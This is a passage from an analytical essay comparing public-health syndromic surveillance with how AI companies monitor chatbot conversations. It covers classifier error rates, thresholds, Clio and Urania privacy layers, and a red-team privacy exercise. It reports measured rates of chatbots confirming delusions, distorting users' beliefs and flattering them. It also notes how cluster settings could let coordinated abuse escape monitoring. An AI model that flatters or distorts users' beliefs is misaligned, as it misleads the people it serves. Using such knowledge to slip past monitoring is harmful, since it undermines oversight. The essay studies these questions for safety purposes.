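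Testing a classifier on a balanced sample hides this problem. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a classifier for language related to delusions, trained and tested on equal numbers of Reddit posts from forums about delusions and from other forums. Its precision (another word for PPV) was 94%, and its sensitivity was 88%. The published figures imply that it wrongly flags between 2% and 6% of ordinary posts. If only one post in 1,000 concerned delusions, its PPV would be below 5%.

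### How often syndrome definitions are right

Syndromic surveillance has had trouble with false alarms from the start. After September 2001, designers set very low alarm thresholds to avoid missing an attack, and the false alerts made the systems less useful, according to *Patient, physician, encounter, and billing characteristics predict the accuracy of syndromic surveillance* (Cadieux, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2012). But the definitions used to sort patients into syndromes have a much higher PPV than the classifier in the invented example.

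Cadieux and colleagues checked patients' charts for 4,330 doctor visits in Quebec whose billing codes matched one of five syndromes. The charts confirmed the syndrome in 68.5% of cases, and least often for fever. The codes were more reliable when the doctor had recently billed many visits for the same syndrome, and less reliable when the doctor was busy or the patient was older.

Bouchouar, Hetman and Hanley (2021), in *Development and validation of an automated emergency department-based syndromic surveillance system*, did a similar check in Yukon, Canada. The PPV ranged from 49% to 90% across syndromes, and from 63% to 94% after they refined the definitions. The largest source of errors in the stomach-illness syndrome was the code for abdominal pain. Of 571 flagged visits with this code, 456 were unrelated or unclear. They dropped the code, along with related terms such as "appendicitis",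 which helped raise the syndrome's PPV from 49% to 79%.

Such refinements can also remove real cases. The PPV for mumps rose from 51% to 94%, but flagged visits fell from 57 to 17, so the number of real cases found fell from about 29 to 16.

These definitions do well mainly because the illnesses are common. Yukon's definition of influenza-like illness flagged 477 of about 19,000 visits. About 420 of those flags were correct, or one for every 45 visits overall. It wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the other visits. If influenza-like illness had been as rare as the harm in the invented example, the same definition would have had a PPV of about 0.3%, even if it had caught every case.

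### Judging one conversation and noticing a rise

A low PPV makes it wasteful to investigate individual flags, but the total number of flags can still reveal a rise. Suppose the harm in the example triples, from 100 conversations a day to 300. The classifier then flags 180 more conversations than before. If chance is the only source of variation, the standard deviation of the daily total is roughly the square root of that total, or about 100. The rise is 1.8 standard deviations, too small to trigger an alarm set at three.

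A better classifier would make the rise easier to detect, even though its PPV would still be low. With a specificity of 99.99%, there would be about 1,000 false flags a day, and the baseline PPV would increase to only 8%. But the standard deviation would fall to about 33, so the same 180 extra flags would be more than five standard deviations above the baseline. The company would know within a day that something had changed.

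Collecting data over more days can partly make up for a less accurate classifier. Using the original classifier, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4 would typically signal on the fourth day.

However, false flags also vary for reasons other than chance. If their number drifts by 2% from day to day because people ask about different things, that alone gives a standard deviation of 200, which is larger than the rise. A small drop in the classifier's specificity, from 99.9% to 99.898%, would produce 200 more false flags a day, about as many as a tripling of the harm would add.

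### Testing thousands of clusters every day

A company that looks for unknown harms has to test many clusters at once. If it tests 5,000 a day and raises an alarm whenever a count would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.01), it should expect 50 false alarms a day even if nothing unusual is happening.

The simplest remedy is for the company to decide how many false alarms its staff can check and set the threshold to match. Five a day across 5,000 clusters means p = 0.001. A cluster that averages 100 conversations a day, with a standard deviation of 10, would then need about 31 extra conversations to trigger an alarm, compared with 23 at p = 0.01. To limit false alarms across all clusters to one day in 20, the company would have to set p at 0.00001, and the same cluster would need about 43 extra conversations.

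False-discovery control limits the share of alarms that are false rather than the number of false alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the day's p-values from smallest to largest. If the company accepts that 20% of its alarms will be false, the procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.2 × 1 ÷ 5,000, or 0.00004, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It finds the last p-value below its limit and reports the cluster with that p-value and all the clusters before it.

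Suppose ten clusters raise alarms, and the largest of their p-values is just under 0.0004. Among 5,000 clusters, chance would produce about two p-values that small, so about two of the ten alarms are probably false. The threshold is strict on quiet days and loosens when many clusters have really risen. That flexibility is useful during a product launch, when staff expect several real changes and would rather check a few false leads than miss one.

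Both remedies need accurate p-values. If a program calculates them as if only chance affected the counts, but the counts vary one and a half times as much as chance alone would produce, a threshold of three standard deviations is really a threshold of two. False alarms would rise from about 7 a day to about 114. A company should therefore estimate the variation from each cluster's past counts.

### One school outbreak, analysed more finely

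Dividing the data into smaller groups can make an outbreak stand out, but it also adds tests. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues measured both effects using an outbreak of vomiting and diarrhoea that affected 150 children at a grade school. Of these children, 65 went to the same emergency department, and a doctor there reported the outbreak that day. The hospital did not yet belong to the city's surveillance system, so the health department obtained its records afterwards and reran the daily analyses to see whether the system would have detected the outbreak.

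The routine analyses examined vomiting and diarrhoea separately and grouped patients of all ages together. On the first day they produced one clear signal: six patients with diarrhoea from the school's postcode, compared with an expected 0.2. This was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but the cluster was small and ranked only 25th by size among the 138 local signals in the study period, so staff would probably not have investigated it. The analyses produced no signal on the second day.

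The hospital had recorded some children under vomiting and others under diarrhoea, which split the outbreak between two categories. When the researchers looked only at patients aged 5 to 17, they found five signals over the two days, including one of 13 children with vomiting from the school's postcode, when four were expected. None had a smaller p-value than the original signal, but repeated signals among schoolchildren, by both hospital and postcode, would have been harder to dismiss.

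The researchers knew which age group to examine because they already knew about the outbreak. A department without that knowledge would have to run every combination of age group and syndrome every day. Balter and colleagues simulated this with four age groups and three syndrome groups (vomiting, diarrhoea, and both together), which produced 296 additional signals a year. The existing analyses produced about 86 a year, and staff had been unable to link any of the local ones to an outbreak. With more than one stomach-illness signal a day to check, staff might well have missed the outbreak at the school anyway.

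An AI company would face the same problem on a larger scale. Dividing 5,000 clusters by ten languages and three model versions gives 150,000 tests, and 1,500 false alarms a day at p = 0.01. A better approach would be to keep the daily tests broad and use the finer groups to examine whatever those tests flag. This might have worked in New York, because the routine analysis did produce a signal and a check of the patients' ages would probably have pointed to a school. The company could also add one fine division temporarily, such as separate counts for a new model in the month after its release.

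### How common rare harms in chats seem to be

The invented base rate of one in 100,000 is lower than most published estimates for chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental distress. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments or take over personal decisions. The severe level for beliefs includes cases in which Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information. The three severe rates below are given as "one in" figures in The Decoder.

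| What the classifier looked for | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (ChatGPT) | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot (ChatGPT) | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs (Claude) | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
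| Severe potential to replace moral judgments (Claude) | 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Severe potential to take over decisions (Claude) | 1 in 6,000 conversations |
| Severe vulnerability of the user (Claude) | About 1 in 300 conversations |

The two companies' figures are not comparable, because a user who sends hundreds of messages a week has many chances to be counted once. They also measure different things. Only the three rows on distorted beliefs, moral judgments and decisions concern possible harm from the chatbot itself, since a user in crisis may receive excellent help.

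OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can considerably alter such low estimates, and that its figures may change as its methods improve. The announcement gives no error rates for these estimates. It reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users showed signs of illness.

The missing error rates matter because a flag rate includes false flags. If the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) is known, a standard correction gives the true rate:

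true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 0.15% of conversations. If its specificity is 99.95%, the true rate of harm is about 0.11%. At 99.90%, the true rate is about 0.06%, and at 99.85% it is zero, because every flag is false. To tell these cases apart, a company would need to test the classifier on tens of thousands of conversations known to be harmless.

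Sharma and colleagues published much more about their errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the Haiku step wrongly discarded about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

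This test is too small to confirm the severe rates. A rate of one in 1,300 means about 1,140 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, or roughly 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the conversations it read as severe, errors could explain the entire figure. Even finding no errors in 50 random conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The 50 conversations in this test are more informative than a random 50 because they deliberately included many that an earlier classifier had rated severe, but under the "within one level" standard, a moderate case rated severe still counts as a success.

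The study's confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. For example, Sharma and colleagues estimate that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. They say their results give a broad understanding of patterns, not high-precision estimates.

Their results suggest a way to raise the PPV. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If a classifier examines only the riskiest subjects, the base rate is higher. In the invented example, suppose 90 of the 100 harmful conversations fall within 5% of the traffic. Examining only that part would give 81 true flags and about 500 false ones, for a PPV of 14% instead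 of 0.9%. But the company would miss the ten harmful conversations elsewhere, and any new harm that arose in a subject it considered safe.

Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, is a more common problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. A classifier using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader flagged sycophancy in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Staff checked a small subset by hand, using conversations that users had permitted them to review. False alarms distort the estimate less when a problem is this common. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of good conversations, the true share would still be about 8%.

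### What Clio revealed about Anthropic's classifiers

Sorting flags by subject can show where false alarms come from. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give every conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. For each cluster of conversations, they compared the average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well (correlation 0.71).

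The most useful results were the clusters where the two measures disagreed. The classifiers had flagged many conversations about job applications and résumés, perhaps because these contain personal details, as do attempts to track someone. They had also flagged harmless programming questions about security or networks, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of creatures in the game *Dungeons & Dragons*.

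In other clusters, the classifiers flagged too little. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

Like Yukon's abdominal-pain code, these subjects give developers something specific to fix. But in the invented example, removing half of the 10,000 false flags would raise the PPV only from 0.9% to 1.8%. Exempting whole subjects would also be risky, because people could disguise harmful requests as games, for example.

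The comparison also could not reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers both made, because Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's concern score as the correct answer. A correlation between cluster averages can be high even if the two measures often disagree about single conversations. The method also needs enough similar errors to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns such as a single example of extreme misuse.

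Sharma and colleagues found a systematic error in their classifier by clustering what it had flagged. The classifier was supposed to find users who treated Claude as a master, but it also flagged users who made Claude address *them* as "Master". A cluster summary made the mistake obvious, although nobody had anticipated it when writing the classifier's instructions.

### Do better readers solve the problem?

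One objection is that these difficulties apply only to older tools. New York's program searched complaints for strings of letters, whereas a language model reads the whole conversation and can often recognise a joke, a quotation or a story. If a model achieved a specificity of 99.999%, the company in the example would have 100 false flags a day and 90 true ones. Staff could read all 190 in a morning, and the base rate would no longer matter much.

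This may be realistic for harms that are easy to define, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The evidence is less encouraging for subtle harms. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tested how well a language model could tell whether a chat message endorsed a delusion, after the researchers had repeatedly refined its instructions. Measured against the majority view of three human raters, the model had a precision of 75% and a sensitivity of 82% for the chatbot's messages, and 67% and 80% for the users' messages.

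Newer models probably do better, but the human raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.60 for the chatbot's messages and 0.53 for the users'). A specificity of 99.999% would mean one false alarm per 100,000 harmless messages. Nobody can measure that if the raters who supply the correct labels disagree about a substantial share of the messages.

A company might instead have a model read each flagged conversation a second time. Suppose the second reading also has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Then 10 of the 10,000 false flags would remain, along with 81 true ones, for a PPV of 89%.

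But similar models will often make the same mistakes. If the second reading repeated half of the first one's errors, 5,000 false flags would remain and the PPV would be 1.6%. Anthropic's guidance describes one such shared error, Claude's tendency to name a problem, however minor. Averaging ten readings would reduce random mistakes but leave this tendency unchanged. A model from another company might help if it made different mistakes.

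A constant bias matters less when the aim is to detect a rise, because it affects the baseline and today's count equally. But a change in what people talk about can cause a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily false flags concern *Dungeons & Dragons*, and a new edition of the game doubles the number of conversations about it. The total would rise by 1,000 flags, or about ten standard deviations, and set off an alarm. Having the same model reread the conversations would not correct the error. If the company counted flags separately for each cluster, staff would see immediately that the rise came from conversations about a game.

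The company also has to measure its errors, and false flags are much easier to measure than missed cases. People can estimate the PPV by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. But the classifier in the example misses only ten harmful conversations a day among the nearly ten million it does not flag. Someone who read 100,000 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding even one missed case. The company can estimate sensitivity by planting test conversations, but only for harms that someone has thought to imitate.

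## Privacy: what aggregation protects and what it hides

A new harm begins with a few people, and privacy rules suppress small groups because their members are the easiest to identify. A cluster of 40,000 conversations about job applications reveals nothing about any one applicant. A cluster of three conversations about a rare side effect of a drug might identify someone to a relative or an employer. But a company would want to see those three conversations if its chatbot had started to recommend a dangerous dose.

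### How long a minimum delays detection

An aggregation threshold is the minimum number of users or conversations a cluster needs before anyone may see it. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation per million, a company handles 10 million conversations a day, and a cluster needs 50 accounts. The harm then produces ten conversations a day. If each comes from a different user and the program puts them all in one cluster, the cluster reaches the minimum in five days. If the company analyses only a 1% sample, it collects one such conversation every ten days and needs 500 days:

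days to reach the minimum = minimum ÷ (cases per day × share sampled)

By then the harm has affected 50 people in the first case and 5,000 in the second. A faster-growing harm would reach the minimum sooner, but it would affect just as many people first. If the harm doubled every week, the 1% sample would reveal it in about 40 days, after it had affected about 5,000 people.

Both assumptions are optimistic. A user who returns every day adds conversations to the cluster but no new accounts. If the program splits the cases evenly among five clusters, each takes five times as long to reach the minimum. The period each run covers also matters, because a company that clusters each day's conversations separately would find ten cases a day and never reach 50, even if it analysed every conversation.

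Sampling causes most of the delay in this example, and a large company could afford to sample more. At the price Anthropic reported in 2024, clustering all 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900 a day.

### Clio's four layers

Formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to the written descriptions Clio produces, so Tamkin and colleagues rely on four layers of protection. First, they instruct the model that summarises each conversation to leave out private information, including all proper nouns. Second, the program discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Third, they instruct the model that writes each cluster's title and description to omit private information. Finally, a model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Information about a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff,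 counts as private, as does information about an individual.

To test the layers, the researchers had a model grade text from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (entirely general). They counted grades of 1 and 2 as private, but not 3, which meant that the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. In an audit of 5,000 conversations (a table in the same paper gives 25,000), about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

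Because the grader was also a model, the researchers tested it on 1,237 examples, after inserting invented private details into about half of them. It classified 98% correctly. This is reassuring about names and addresses, but less so about ordinary facts that identify someone only in combination, such as an age, a job and an illness. *CLIOPATRA* reports attacks on a local copy of Clio that extracted private medical facts from up to 65% of invented chats, but from only 2% when the copy used Claude models and processed 100,000 conversations.

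The first layer can hide a harm even when the cluster is large. Suppose 200 users ask about stomach pains after taking the same brand of supplement. The summaries omit proper nouns, so they would mention only "a supplement" and leave out the brand, which is the first thing an epidemiologist would want to know. The conversations would probably join a much larger cluster of ordinary health questions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may prevent Clio from identifying some important clusters, including some about public figures or organisations.

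### Identifying strings planted in invented conversations

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how easily cluster descriptions can leak personal details when they quote users. Mehta generated 3,000 invented conversations on 24 topics and planted identifying strings, such as unique email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. A program clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 54 clusters, 52 contained planted strings, and the descriptions of 50 of those 52 revealed at least one.

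Mehta then set the program to publish only clusters with at least 25 conversations and to blank out anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. No planted string appeared in the descriptions, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Neither result is surprising, because descriptions that quote users will often include their personal details, and the program was written to recognize the planted strings. Mehta did not test the two protections separately, so blanking out the strings might have been enough on its own. The leak rate doesn't apply to Clio, which instructs a model to describe each cluster without private information.

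The minimum removed 22 clusters, which made up 41% of all clusters but contained only about 7% of the planted strings, and so probably about 7% of the conversations. A minimum can therefore hide two fifths of the subjects while barely changing the overall picture of use. A new harm would probably start as one of those small clusters.

### Safety runs have no minimum

The four layers apply in full only when Anthropic uses Clio for research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes "a different version of Clio" for safety work. According to Tamkin and colleagues, this version skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit of the clusters. A few authorised staff can trace its results to accounts, open example conversations from a cluster, and review flagged accounts by hand.

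Anthropic's own search for new harms therefore doesn't have to wait for 50 accounts. In the invented example, the first day's ten conversations could form a visible cluster if the safety run covered all traffic. With a 1% sample, collecting ten would still take 100 days.

Even without a minimum, k-means may put the ten conversations into a larger cluster about something else, especially if the number of clusters is set too low. Anthropic keeps that number secret because abusers could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity would probably escape notice.

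The minimum cluster size mainly disadvantages people outside the safety team. Outside researchers and the public see only clusters that meet it, so they cannot check whether the company noticed a small harm early or how it responded. Anthropic acknowledges the broader problem that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on how people use AI.

Some conversations are missing from both versions. The published research excludes business customers. Safety runs include some of the traffic from developers who build on Claude, but none from certain trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. Neither version would show a harm that arose only in an application built by one of those organisations.

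### What health departments may see

Health departments also show investigators more than they show the public. New York's daily files have no minimum count, so an analyst can notice the next day that a single patient had an unusual complaint. But the files contain no names, so only the hospital can find the patient's chart.

Two institutions have to cooperate before anyone can link a complaint to a named patient. But an AI company holds both the conversations and the account details, so only its own access rules keep the two separate.

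The main medical privacy law in the United States is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule generally forbids hospitals to disclose identifiable health information without the patient's authorisation, except for purposes such as treatment and payment. Section 164.512(b) of the rule also lets hospitals disclose this information without authorisation to public health authorities that the law allows to collect it for preventing or controlling disease, injury or disability.

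HIPAA permits a hospital to disclose patient information to a health authority for public health purposes but does not require it to. State or local law usually imposes any duty to report. The hospital must normally disclose only the minimum necessary, though it may rely on the health authority's statement of what it needs.

CDC has different rules for sharing detailed and public data. In its national syndromic programme, state and local health departments control who else can see their detailed records. In WONDER, its public database of deaths, CDC hides any state or county count below ten. A member of the public therefore cannot learn from WONDER that a county had three deaths, even though the local epidemiologist investigating them can see all three.

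Anthropic's two versions of Clio follow a similar pattern, but Anthropic runs them under its own terms and privacy policy. A health department acts under laws that legislators can change and courts can interpret. The HIPAA exception covers only public health purposes, while Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic can also use Clio's findings to improve its products. HIPAA mainly binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so the words "short of breath" in a hospital's records may have more legal protection than a long conversation about the same symptom with a consumer chatbot, which HIPAA usually does not cover.

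### Differential privacy

Three of Clio's four privacy layers depend on a model following instructions, and a minimum cluster size does not always hide small groups within a cluster. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report leaves out the high-frustration category, readers can work out that it contains one user.

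Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal, whatever a model does. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A program M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

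Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose δ is zero and a result has a 0.5% probability without a particular conversation. Including that conversation could raise the probability to at most 0.55% with ε = 0.1, or 74% with ε = 5.

Differentially private programs add random noise to the data they publish. For a single count, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 ÷ ε is enough. At ε = 0.1, that is 14, which hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 10 impossible to distinguish from zero. At ε = 1, it is only 1.4, so a rise from 10 to 20 would still be clear. Differential privacy can therefore allow a company to publish fairly small counts for a category it already knows, but finding a new category is much harder.

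### How Urania clusters conversations under differential privacy

Urania, the Google research system, summarises and embeds conversations as Clio does. It then uses a differentially private version of k-means to calculate cluster centres with added noise, and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a minimum.

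For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the conversations and assigns each one up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. A model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, so it cannot copy a user's words or follow an instruction hidden in a chat.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared its descriptions with those from a simplified copy of Clio and calculated the share of the copy's topics that Urania also covered.

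| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to about 300 at the strongest. Between the "very low" and "low" settings, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but their test could not show which. If it leaves out rare subjects first, it would lose the subjects most likely to contain a new harm.

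Even the "high privacy" setting is weak by the definition's standard. Its total ε, including the noise for cluster sizes and for building the keyword list, is 5, which allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely.

Some of the private descriptions were also too vague to be useful. For example, one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The copy of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When a model compared pairs of descriptions, it picked Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored them separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so that result means little.

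The keyword list is a particular obstacle to finding emergent harms. If no keyword fits a new harm, its cluster will get a description made from existing keywords. Urania can build its list from the conversations, but it then keeps only keywords that occur in enough of them, so a keyword for a new harm must still reach a minimum count. Liu and colleagues consider it an open problem to update the list for new topics as conversations arrive. *CALLIOPE* (2026) proposes a differentially private method that doesn't use embeddings and is meant to capture emerging topics better.

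### Urania on real conversations

In November 2026, Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, by Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, which used Urania to analyse 2.1 million real Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. Nobody looked at an image or read a prompt. The study described about 800 clusters, including "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". Its total ε was at most 0.04, which means one conversation can change the probability of any result by only about 4%.

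Random sampling probably explains much of this low figure. A conversation has less effect on the results if it is unlikely to be sampled. For example, an analysis with an ε of 1.6 has an ε of about 0.04 when run on a random 1% of conversations. But gaining privacy this way can make detection much slower. In the invented example, a 1% sample increased the delay from five days to 500.

The study shows that differential privacy can work at scale for describing common uses, but it was not a search for unknown ones. For the social category, Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only clusters that matched trends they had already found in the press, on social media or in blog posts. They also excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The noise added for privacy prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories.

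The methods in both Google papers protect single conversations, but a person may have many. If a user has 30 conversations in the data, the limit on privacy loss, ε, is 30 times as high for all of them together. An ε of 0.04 per conversation becomes 1.2, so the user's whole history could make a result about 3.3 times as likely. An ε of 5 becomes 150, which offers no practical protection. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night about the same illness is therefore less protected than someone who asks once.

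### The red-team exercise at Imperial College London

Before Anthropic released the clusters from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, it gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, along with a description of the harms it wanted to prevent. These included linking a person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about someone, and exposing a small group or an organisation. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to find such a case, and could get more credits if needed.

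The team did not identify any user or find any breach of Anthropic's privacy standard. It linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained wording distinctive of that project. Many unrelated people use the project, so the link exposed nobody.

This is stronger evidence than the model's audit in 2024, because skilled people were trying to defeat the protections. But they had only two weeks and one set of clusters, which Anthropic's staff had already read and partly redacted. *CLIOPATRA* argues that the exercise does not rule out its attack, which Anthropic considers possible but impractical.

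In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies. It also plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording, and to try the team's linking method on future releases.

Anthropic has not given the new minimum. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the size of each pilot study, a minimum of 50 means that a subject must occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to appear. A hypothetical minimum of 500 would raise that to one in 500.

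At the rates Sharma and colleagues estimated, a study of this size would contain about 190 conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs and about 120 with severe potential to replace the user's moral judgments. If each kind formed a single cluster, both would pass a minimum of 50 but not a minimum of 500. In the example at the start of this section, a minimum of 500 would raise the delay from five days to 50 days with full coverage, and from 500 days to almost 14 years with a 1% sample.

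A larger sample could make up for a higher minimum. With 2.5 million conversations and a minimum of 500, a subject would again need to occur in only one conversation in 5,000. At the 2024 price, the analysis would cost about $1,200 instead of $120. Anthropic could therefore raise the minimum and still find smaller subjects in its outside studies, but it would have to analyze more users' conversations.

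The minimum could also vary with the subject. Anthropic notes that narrowing a cluster to 20 identifiable people is much worse if they want to end a relationship than if they like swimming. But a rule based on sensitivity would set the highest minimums for subjects such as self-harm and delusions, where early detection matters most. For those subjects, outsiders would depend even more on what the company's safety staff found and chose to publish.

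### Harms to groups

An aggregate result can harm people without identifying any of them. In 1983, the CDC listed Haitians among the groups at higher risk of AIDS. The list named no patients, but Haitian immigrants faced discrimination in jobs and housing. The CDC removed Haitians from the list in 1985.

Clusters could do similar damage. If a company reported that speakers of a minority language were unusually likely to ask how to avoid the police, readers might become suspicious of all of them, including those who had never used the chatbot. Raising the minimum would not help, because the finding would come from thousands of conversations. Differential privacy would not help either, because it hides the effect of any one conversation but is designed to preserve patterns that many share.

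Tamkin and colleagues recognise this risk. Under Anthropic's later privacy standard, facts about a group count as a privacy harm only when the group is so small that membership exposes individuals. Facts about large groups do not count, because they are the purpose of the research. The standard leaves other concerns to the design and approval of each study. This is a reasonable definition of privacy, but it means the Imperial team was not looking for harm to large groups. Someone who knows the group would have to judge whether to publish such a finding and how to word it.

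### The objection that users never agreed

Some people object to the monitoring itself, however well it hides identities, because they wrote to a chatbot for help and did not agree to be monitored. Tamkin and colleagues accept that users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. They reply that Anthropic's terms and privacy policy allow the analysis, that the company has published how the tool works, and that no employee reads the conversations in research runs. They also consulted civil society groups and changed parts of the system in response.

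The appeal to the terms is the weakest of these replies, since few people read the terms. Emergency patients don't consent to syndromic surveillance either, but the case for it rests on a public benefit and on laws that limit who may collect the data and why. An AI company can claim a similar benefit when it finds a dangerous fault in its chatbot, but the claim is less convincing when the company uses the same conversations to improve a product.

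Monitoring could also make the data worse. Mehta warns that people may stop asking chatbots about mental health crises, domestic violence or immigration if they fear their questions will appear in published reports. *CanaryBench* did not measure this effect. If it occurs, the people most at risk would disappear from the logs, and safety staff might mistake their absence for a fall in distress.

Mehta recommends that companies let users opt out of such analysis. This could work for research, although the results would be less representative if the people who opted out used the chatbot differently. Anthropic was stricter in one pilot study, using coding conversations only from people who had agreed to let the company train models on their data. An opt-out would defeat the purpose of safety runs, because spammers and fraudsters would be especially likely to opt out.

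Safety runs therefore need protections that don't depend on consent, such as strict limits on who may see the results and outside checks that staff obey those limits. The Imperial exercise was not such a check, because Anthropic's privacy standard for it excluded internal use of the tool. The red team tested Anthropic's published clusters, not the version that lets staff trace a conversation to an account.

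## How a signal is confirmed before anyone acts

Safety staff who can trace a suspicious cluster to its accounts still have to find out whether anything is wrong. Epidemiologists split that question into parts, because evidence can answer one part without answering the others.

Suppose a program reports twelve patients with vomiting at one hospital, where it had predicted four. That report is a signal. If staff confirm that all twelve were vomiting and find that nine had been at the same wedding, they have a verified event. If a laboratory then finds norovirus in the patients' stool and investigators trace it to the wedding cake, they know the cause. Whether to respond depends on what harm can still be prevented. The guests have already eaten the cake, but a response could protect other customers if the bakery is making another one.

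A chatbot company would go through similar stages. A growing cluster of chats in which the chatbot discourages people from seeing a lawyer is a signal. It becomes a verified event once staff establish that the chatbot does this more often than before. The cause might be last week's update, and the response might be to withdraw it.

The stages don't always come in this order. New York's health department has warned the public before it knew the cause of an illness. It has also known the cause of an epidemic but been able to do little except recommend hand-washing.

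### How New York follows up a signal

Balter and colleagues describe the checks the department used in its first three years. An analyst and a doctor decided together whether to investigate a signal and how thoroughly, and they generally began with the checks that took the least effort.

For a citywide signal, staff checked whether one or two hospitals accounted for most of the extra cases. For a local signal, they started with the list of patients. When they phoned the emergency departments, they also asked doctors and nurses to report any new groups of patients with similar symptoms, and any severe illness in young, otherwise healthy people. They could also check for the same rise in other data, such as sales of non-prescription medicines.

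If staff were still concerned, they asked the hospitals for a log of complaints from midnight to midday, so they didn't have to wait for the next morning's file. Eight hospitals could send this log electronically. The others photocopied their paper logbooks, blacked out identifying details and faxed the pages to the department, where staff coded the entries by hand.

Staff read medical charts for the few signals that still looked serious, and occasionally phoned patients to ask whether they had recovered. The charts often didn't help much, because emergency doctors write short histories with little detail about where a patient might have caught an illness.

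Specimens were the hardest evidence to get. Most patients had gone home by the time the program produced a signal. Hospitals did not want to collect more specimens routinely, because the results rarely change how a doctor treats diarrhoea and the tests cost money and take effort.

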